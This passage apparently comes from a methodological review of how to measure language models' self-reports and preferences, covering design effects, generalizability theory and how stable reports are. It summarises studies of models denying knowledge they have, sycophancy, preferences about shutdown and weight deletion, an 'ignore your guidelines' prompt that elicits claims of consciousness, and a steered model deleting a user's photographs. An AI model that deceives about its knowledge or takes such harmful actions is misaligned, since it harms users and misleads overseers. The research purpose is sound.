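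The earlier formula for the equivalent number of independent answers, applied to each question, shows how much information is lost. Survey statisticians call its denominator the design effect. If answers to the same question correlate at 0.5, the 360 answers are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. If they correlate at 0.97, the 360 are equivalent to about 12. A correlation that high occurred in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), where the small model Qwen3-8B made each numerical judgment twice. The two answers to an item correlated at about 0.97, so the pair was equivalent to 1.02 independent answers.

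The unit of analysis depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. If a researcher is only describing a model's answers to these 12 questions, all 360 answers add precision. If the claim extends to questions outside the study, the 12 questions are a small sample.

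Paraphrases do not add new questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that start to behave harmfully after narrow training, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the replies to them as one cluster. This reduces 195 prompt labels to 75 clusters. Ignoring clusters can make the standard error much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard error for a reading test tripled after a correction for questions that shared a passage.

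### Resampling questions and fitting mixed models

A bootstrap that resamples whole questions, like the one for alpha, accounts for this structure. In Balani and Panda's data, average instability is 0.150 higher for the experience questions than for the philosophical questions. Resampling the four questions of each kind thousands of times gives a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.19. That interval is too narrow, because four questions are too few to show how much such questions vary. A t-interval, which allows for the small number of questions, runs from about 0.08 to 0.22.

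Formulas that correct standard errors for clustering are also unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of roughly 50. It warns that when the clusters are 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time.

A mixed model estimates the sources of variation together:

answer = average + effect of the kind of question + question + wording + residual

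The question and wording terms are random effects, meaning that the analyst treats the questions and wordings as draws from larger pools and estimates how much each pool varies. Balani and Panda fitted such a model with a random effect for question and found differences between kinds of question that were significant at p < 0.001. They note that this analysis uses all 360 answers, but the extra answers help only a little. The estimated variance between questions of one kind was 0.002, so the average of four questions has a standard error of at least √(0.002/4) = 0.022, however often the language model answers each one. Each question also had only one wording, so no analysis of these data can separate the effect of a question from the effect of its wording.

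If each of 100 items has its own paraphrases, their effects mostly average out in the total score. The effect of an instruction such as "answer with a number from 1 to 5" does not, because the same instruction applies to every item. *The Unsampled Truth* varied both kinds of wording in 13 small models. In most of them, changing the task instruction or the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E) shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. A study that paraphrases only its items can therefore miss the larger source of variation.

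### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on choices made by the researcher. It starts from the object of measurement, here the model, and treats each choice that could have been different, such as the wording or the item, as a facet. A facet is random if the researcher wants the results to hold beyond the levels in the study. The theory then splits the total variance into parts:

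| Part | What it means | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models score higher across all wordings and items | Nothing, because this is the signal |
| Wording | Some wordings draw higher ratings from every model | More wordings |
| Item | Some items draw higher ratings from every model | More items |
| Model × wording | A wording raises one model's ratings more than another's | More wordings |
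| Model × item | An item raises one model's ratings more than another's | More items |
| Resampling | The same prompt draws different answers | More samples, wordings or items |

A coefficient then estimates how well a given design would work. For a fixed set of items, k wordings and n samples per wording, the coefficient for ranking models is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_model×wording/k + V_resampling/(kn))

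A wording that raises every model's rating equally does not change the ranking, so the formula for G omits V_wording. Such a wording does change the level, so Φ, the coefficient for estimating a model's level, adds V_wording/k to the denominator. G and Φ extend the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC, respectively, to several sources of error. Like the ICC, both fall when the models hardly differ.

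The object of measurement can also be something other than the model, such as the patient in Baihan Lin's *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (2026). Lin combined 11 models with different wordings and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and applied them to 189 interviews. Stable differences between patients explained 10.5% of the variance in scores, and the choice of model explained 30.0%. The level coefficient was 0.11 for a single combination of model, wording and format, and only 0.53 for an average over 11 models, five wordings and three formats.

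### Dividing a budget of 100 answers

Suppose a model rates one statement about itself, the variance between wordings is 0.09 and the resampling variance is 0.25. The standard error of the average rating is

SE = √(0.09/k + 0.25/(kn))

The standard error is √(0.09 + 0.0025) = 0.30 with 100 samples of one wording, and √(0.009 + 0.0025) = 0.11 with ten samples of each of ten wordings. A researcher who used one wording and ignored the wording variance would report 0.05, because one wording isn't enough to estimate that variance.

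To calculate the two coefficients, suppose the variance between models is 0.10 and the wording variance has two components, 0.04 common to all models and 0.05 specific to each model.

| Wordings × samples | Standard error | G (ranking models) | Φ (fixing a level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 2 × 50 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
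| 50 × 2 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

More wordings always help, but someone has to write each one and check that it still asks the same thing. If a new wording costs C times as much as an answer, the best number of samples per wording is

n = √(C × V_resampling / V_wording)

In this example, ten samples per wording are best if a wording costs as much as 36 answers.

Tagliabue and Dung's wellbeing totals show the same effect in real self-reports. For Opus 4, the variance was about 81 between the six prompts and about 18 between runs of one prompt. If the six prompts are a fair sample of irrelevant changes, 20 runs of one prompt give a standard error of about 9 points, whereas counting only the variance between runs would give about 1 point. Under the same assumption, two runs of each prompt, 12 in all, give a standard error of 3.9 points, and all 120 runs give 3.7.

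In Miller's example, the probability of a "yes" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of yes/no questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third compared with asking once, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to save samples, because at temperature zero each of these questions gets a fixed "yes" or "no", and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

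### How much of a measured preference belongs to the model?

Studies of models' preferences have reached conflicting conclusions, but they used different models, different outcomes and different methods. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, held the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the method. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (its stored parameters), repetitive work and human oversight. It used five instruments, or ways of eliciting a preference, with five repetitions of each at temperature 1:

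- a forced choice between two described outcomes
- a ramp of numbered levels, which finds the point at which the model stops collecting points because of a stated cost
- the same kind of ramp with levels described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a prediction of the model's own next choice

Hung turned 11,400 answers into scores and put them on a common scale for each model and instrument. The analysis needed complete data, which only five of the eight models supplied. The variance divided as follows:

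| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Repetition of the same measurement | 31.1% |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% |
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% |

The model × outcome part is how one model's preferences differ from other models' regardless of instrument. The three-way part is how much that difference changes with the instrument, and it makes up 87.6% of the two combined. This share is far above the noise floor. In simulated data with no instrument effect, it averaged 27.8% and exceeded 36.5% in only one simulation in 20. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that did not suit the verbal ramp.

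From the variances behind these shares, the coefficient for five instruments and five repetitions is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

The coefficient is 0.051 for one instrument and one repetition. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten raises it only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.516. Hung estimates that a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 38 instruments.

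The formula behind Hung's coefficient of 0.348 covers only how the five models differ from one another and leaves out preferences they all share. It is therefore narrower than Hung's description of it as the extent to which a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes generalises to other instruments. For one model's ranking, the outcome variance (0.1883) counts as signal and the instrument × outcome variance (0.3124) counts as error. The coefficient is then about 0.65 for the full design and 0.21 for a single measurement, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments. The data therefore support "this model prefers A to B" better than "this model prefers A to B more strongly than other models do", although a single measurement is weak evidence for either.

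The coefficients also varied greatly between outcomes. The coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, the only one above 0.80. Hung could not detect any stable difference between models for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation or memory across conversations. This does not mean that models are indifferent to these outcomes.

The main result has several limits. The analysis excluded Claude, which refused 18.4% of the scored prompts, along with Llama and Hermes, but kept Gemini, although 96% of Gemini's answers to the trade-off question were exactly zero. Each instrument had one wording, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of its phrasing. The figure of 38 also assumes that new instruments are random draws from a wide pool. In the average profile of outcomes, the forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the self-prediction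 but at 0.01 with the numbered ramp. Adding 33 close variants of existing instruments would not produce the result the formula predicts.

### The same problem inside models

Wording has a similar effect on measurements that don't rely on a model's answers. To test whether a model recognises an evaluation, researchers compare its activations (the numbers it computes internally) on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference defines a direction, and the model's score measures how well that direction separates new examples of the two kinds.

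Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. In four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the score tended to rise with size for 21 pairs and fall for 15. The correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, so a researcher who used only one pair could have found either trend.

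Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The coefficient for ranking the models with one pair and one sample of test items was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.541. Increasing both would raise it further, because Noël held the number of items fixed when calculating the 0.541 limit.

Noël's design also shows how easily a researcher can overcount wordings. The 36 pairs reuse the same 12 texts, so they are not 36 independent wordings. Treating them as independent gives a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, while accounting for the reuse gives 0.257. A researcher would make the same error in a self-report study by combining six system prompts with six answer instructions and counting 36 independent wordings.

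The exact figures are uncertain because four models from one family provide little information about how much models differ. Two other families showed the same general pattern, with single-pair coefficients ranging from 0.012 to 0.263 across all three families. The 0.8% may also be low partly because the four models' scores, averaged over the pairs, differed by only 0.023.

### Planning a study

No fixed number of runs suits every study. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed repeated answers to questions about brands and withdrew an earlier table of recommended run counts because it came from synthetic data. With five runs, the coefficient G was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question. The versions differed much less than the questions did, so the same resampling noise lowered G more. To reach a G of 0.80, Żatuchin's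 rule sets the number of runs at four times the resampling variance divided by the variance between the questions. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, but the rule follows directly from the formula for G.

A study of self-reports can apply the same reasoning in six steps:

1. State the claim. If it extends to other questions, wordings or models, treat that facet as random.
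2. Run a pilot that crosses the facets. Twenty items, five answer instructions and four samples of each combination take 400 answers per model. At least two samples per combination are necessary to separate resampling from the interaction of item and wording.
3. Estimate the variance components, and report any negative estimate that the analysis sets to zero. Small pilots give rough estimates. If five wordings give a variance of 0.09, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.74, assuming that wording effects follow a normal distribution.
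4. Choose the numbers. With variances of 0.09 and 0.25, a standard error of 0.10 takes 22 wordings with two samples each (44 answers), 14 with five (70 answers) or 12 with ten (120 answers). The cost of writing wordings decides between them.
5. Use the same items and wordings in every condition, so that any effect they have on all conditions cancels out. For paired comparisons of models on benchmarks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that resampling usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Extra samples are therefore worth more in a comparison than in an estimate of one model's level.
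6. Report the variance components and the numbers of items, wordings and samples, with intervals from resampling whole items and whole wordings. The coefficient needs an interval as well. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) obtains one by recalculating the coefficient for many plausible values of the variance components.

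## What does stability say about whether a report is true?

The statistics so far measure how much a model's answers vary. Whether an answer is true also depends on the state it describes, which may change from one conversation to the next. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives the same reading even as the room warms and cools, when a working one would give different readings.

### Four cases

| Case | What produces the answers | Invented example |
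|---|---|---|
| Stable and accurate | A steady state that the answer depends on | A model always says that it cannot open web pages, and it cannot |
| Stable because trained in | Training on a fixed reply, whatever the state | A model always denies having preferences but reliably picks the same tasks |
| Unstable because the state varies | A state that differs between runs | A model's stated confidence changes from run to run, and it is right more often when the figure is high |
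| Unstable because nothing settles the answer | Accidents of sampling and wording | A model names a different favourite colour each time, and its choices favour none of them |

We cannot tell the two stable cases apart, or the two unstable ones, from the answers alone. Suppose a state is present in half of a model's conversations, and the model says "yes" exactly when the state is present. Another model picks "yes" or "no" at random, whatever its state. For both models, the entropy is 0.69 nats and two runs match half the time. Any other statistic computed from the answers will also be the same, apart from sampling error, because the answers have the same distribution. Similarly, a model whose state is always absent and a model trained to deny the state can both say "no" in 99% of runs.

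A researcher can tell the two models apart only by also recording the state in each run. The divergence between answers given with and without the state is 0.69 nats, the largest possible, for the model that reports its state and 0 for the model that guesses. A good instrument should show a large divergence when the state changes and almost none when only the wording changes.

### A steady report of a changing state

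Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, deliberately changed a model's internal state using a "pain direction" that earlier researchers had found in several downloadable models. This direction is a pattern in the activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad feelings. Ferrara added it to the model's activations during a neutral task, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The model could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

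All 17,640 of Qwen2.5-32B's reports stated that nothing had changed, so their entropy is zero. But the model's state had changed. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model began its report. The added direction also affected behaviour. When the model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under the sadness direction.

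Ferrara then trained a small add-on to the model to name the added state, and the trained model was right every time on 40 tasks it had not seen. If five states (none, pain, sadness, fear and a random direction) were equally common, two of its reports from randomly chosen conversations would match only 20% of the time. The untrained model's reports would always match, so a researcher who compared the two models by agreement alone would prefer the untrained one, even though its reports are the same whatever state was added.

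"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state. When Ferrara added the direction to Llama 3.1 8B and had the model complete "I feel:", it often wrote words such as "guilty" but never a word for physical pain. This makes it less surprising that models did not choose "pain", but does not explain why they chose "nothing". The trained add-ons also named new directions correctly only 0–6% of the time, so they had learned a set of labels rather than a general ability to report states.

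### Are steady denials sincere?

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence that models deny sentience while internally representing it as true. They asked eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you are conscious?" They also asked each question about humans and about language models in general, and in a negated form. When Qwen3-32B answered without reasoning first, it gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself.

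They then trained classifiers on the model's activations at the end of a question to estimate whether the true answer was "yes". The training questions had known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A classifier trained only on honest answers might learn to predict the model's answer instead of the true one. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby added questions on which models have a reason to lie, such as whether they know how to build weapons. They also included copies of the training questions with a system prompt that ordered the model always to say "Yes" or always to say "No".

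The most accurate classifier gave an average probability of 0.07 that Qwen is sentient, close to the model's own answer. When the system prompt forced a "Yes", the model's probability of saying it rose to almost 1, but the classifier's estimate stayed below 0.25. On new questions about fraud and hacking, where the model denied knowledge it probably has, the classifier gave a probability close to 1 that the model had that knowledge. The classifier could therefore contradict the model, but it did not contradict the model's usual denial of sentience.

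Two parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. The fraud and hacking questions have the same form and the same true answer as the weapons questions in the training data, so the classifier may partly be recognising that form. Kaiser and Enderby also trained two other kinds of classifier on the same data, and one of these classifiers raised its estimate of the model's sentience from about 0.15 to 0.79 when the system prompt forced a "Yes". They set both classifiers aside as less reliable, and the classifiers' lower accuracy on held-out questions supports that decision.

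Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not show that the denials are accurate. Kaiser and Enderby point out that a model can be truthful, in the sense of not lying, and still lack accurate knowledge of itself. If training leads a model to represent "language models are not conscious" as a fact, its denials will be sincere whether or not they are correct.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the source of denials by OLMo 2, a small open model whose developers published its intermediate training stages and much of its training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the model's initial training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used later to turn it into an assistant. After training on those dialogues, the probability that the model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have"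 with "feelings" rose from 0.001 to 0.25.

The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to "Are you conscious?" and claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst argues that a report is evidence of a state only if the state helps to produce it. The people who chose the training replies could not see the model's states, so their choices did not tie the denials to those states. The same argument applies to models trained to claim consciousness and to high denial rates in general, such as those DeTure measured with DenialBench.

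Šekrst acknowledges that a state may contribute to a sentence even when we know where the sentence came from, since people also learn from others how to talk about feelings. But for people, there is independent evidence that their reports depend on their states. The evidence about OLMo 2 comes from a model with about a billion parameters, so the details may differ in large commercial models.

### Ratings that depend on the question

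Ferrara's models failed to report a state that an experimenter had added. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. They trained probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns.

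The ratings depended on the model's activations. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings changed by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points from the low to the high setting.

But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated. The rating was more strongly related to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In LLaMA 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating was much more closely related to the interest probe (0.77) than to the wellbeing probe (0.10).

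Asking the question also changed what it was meant to measure. The probe score shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Among the combinations with a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. The second figure may be inflated because the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating.

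Any retest that repeats the question word for word also repeats the question's effect on the model, so two ratings may agree partly because the question put the model into a similar state both times.

Martorell and Bianchi checked that pushing along each probe's direction changed the tone of the replies, but they acknowledge that the probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state. They also used only one wording per state.

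Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, changed the context instead of the activations. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model rated how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that supposedly cleared its "internal buffers" and returned it to a neutral state, but actually did nothing.

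After using the tool, models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool that only checked the system's status lowered them by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. Szeider also paired the soothing description with a neutral response from the tool, and the ratings fell about as much (1.29 points), so the description alone was enough to lower them. When told to ignore such language, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

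Models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used them when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The comparison with the status tool partly controls for this. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools was not statistically significant.

### Stable reports and unstable behaviour

Reports can also be checked against behaviour, which needs no access to activations. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted their own behaviour poorly even when they were given the test items. When they were given only a description of the situation, their reports were consistent from sample to sample, but the average correlation with behaviour was only 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any school or university subject. That prediction is perfectly stable, but it can't be used to tell which subjects the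 model gives in on more often.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested when reports predict behaviour. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intentions in a specific task, then the task itself, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. They repeated this under 54 combinations of settings, such as temperature and system prompt, and correlated reports with behaviour within each model. The table's last two columns give the correlation between the same-conversation and separate-conversation results, first for the reports and then for the behaviour.

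| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Consistency of reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, models gave fairly similar reports whether the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in the same conversation or separate ones, but their behaviour differed between the two. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour when both were in the same conversation. Testing them only together would have made the reports look like good predictions of behaviour.

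A report can be informative without being accurate, as with implicit bias. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers in both arrangements. A researcher could use the reports to predict behaviour, but only by reversing them.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different personas. The personas made reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But models whose reports had failed to predict their behaviour in separate conversations still failed with personas. Reports can therefore become more stable without becoming more accurate.

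Even if a report matches the model's behaviour, it may not come from the process it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes the stricter test of whether the report and the behaviour share a cause inside the model. Partway through training on a decision task, a model scored 0.92 on the decisions and 0.83 on how faithfully it described them, although nobody had trained it to describe them. The researchers then intervened on the model's internal mechanisms to compare those behind the decisions with those behind the descriptions. If the two share a cause, the report may be accurate as well as stable.

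### Is stability necessary?

The argument for requiring stability is that if a model's state is the same in two runs, accurate reports of it must also be the same, so any difference between the reports is error. As with any unreliable score, this error limits how strongly the report can correlate with an outside measure. If a single report has reliability R, the correlation cannot exceed √R, so a reliability of 0.36 allows a correlation of at most 0.6.

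This argument assumes that the state did not change between runs, and that assumption needs its own test. With a downloadable model, a researcher can save a conversation and ask the question many times from the same point, so the activations before the question are the same each time, apart from rounding. In fresh conversations, each with a different history, the state may differ, and the measured retest error then includes that real difference.

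The first objection is that context can change the state being reported. Szeider treats stability under irrelevant changes of context as necessary for a faithful report, but also compares the useless tool to a placebo. A patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill, and says so, is not misreporting the pain. Likewise, the soothing description may have changed something in the model, and the lower rating may have correctly reflected that change.

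Whether stability is necessary here depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If it measures how the task is going, it should not have changed, and all four models failed, but a faithful rating of strain could fall. The same question arises for Tagliabue and Dung's wellbeing scale, where asking for a code block raised Claude Opus 4's total by 26 points.

To test the placebo explanation, a researcher would need to repeat the experiment on a downloadable model, using a probe for strain that had already passed tests on unrelated conversations. If the probe score fell along with the rating, and fell more in the runs where the rating fell more, that would support the placebo explanation. If only the rating fell, the model was probably just matching the description.

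The second objection is that unstable answers can still be informative when combined. Suppose a model says "yes" 60% of the time when a state is present and 40% of the time when it is absent. Two answers given in the same state match only 52% of the time, and a single answer is right 60% of the time. But the majority of 101 independent answers is right about 98% of the time, so requiring each answer to be stable would rule out a usable measure.

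Averaging works here only because the state stays the same for all 101 answers and the probability of "yes" depends on it. The researcher therefore has to sample repeatedly from the same point in a conversation and check the averages against an outside measure. Averaging across fresh conversations would mix different states if the state varied between them.

Averaging also removes only the random part of the error. Martorell and Bianchi calculated each rating from the model's probabilities for the ten digits, which is equivalent to averaging an unlimited number of sampled answers. The ratings therefore contained no sampling noise, but they were still only weakly related to the model's state before the question.
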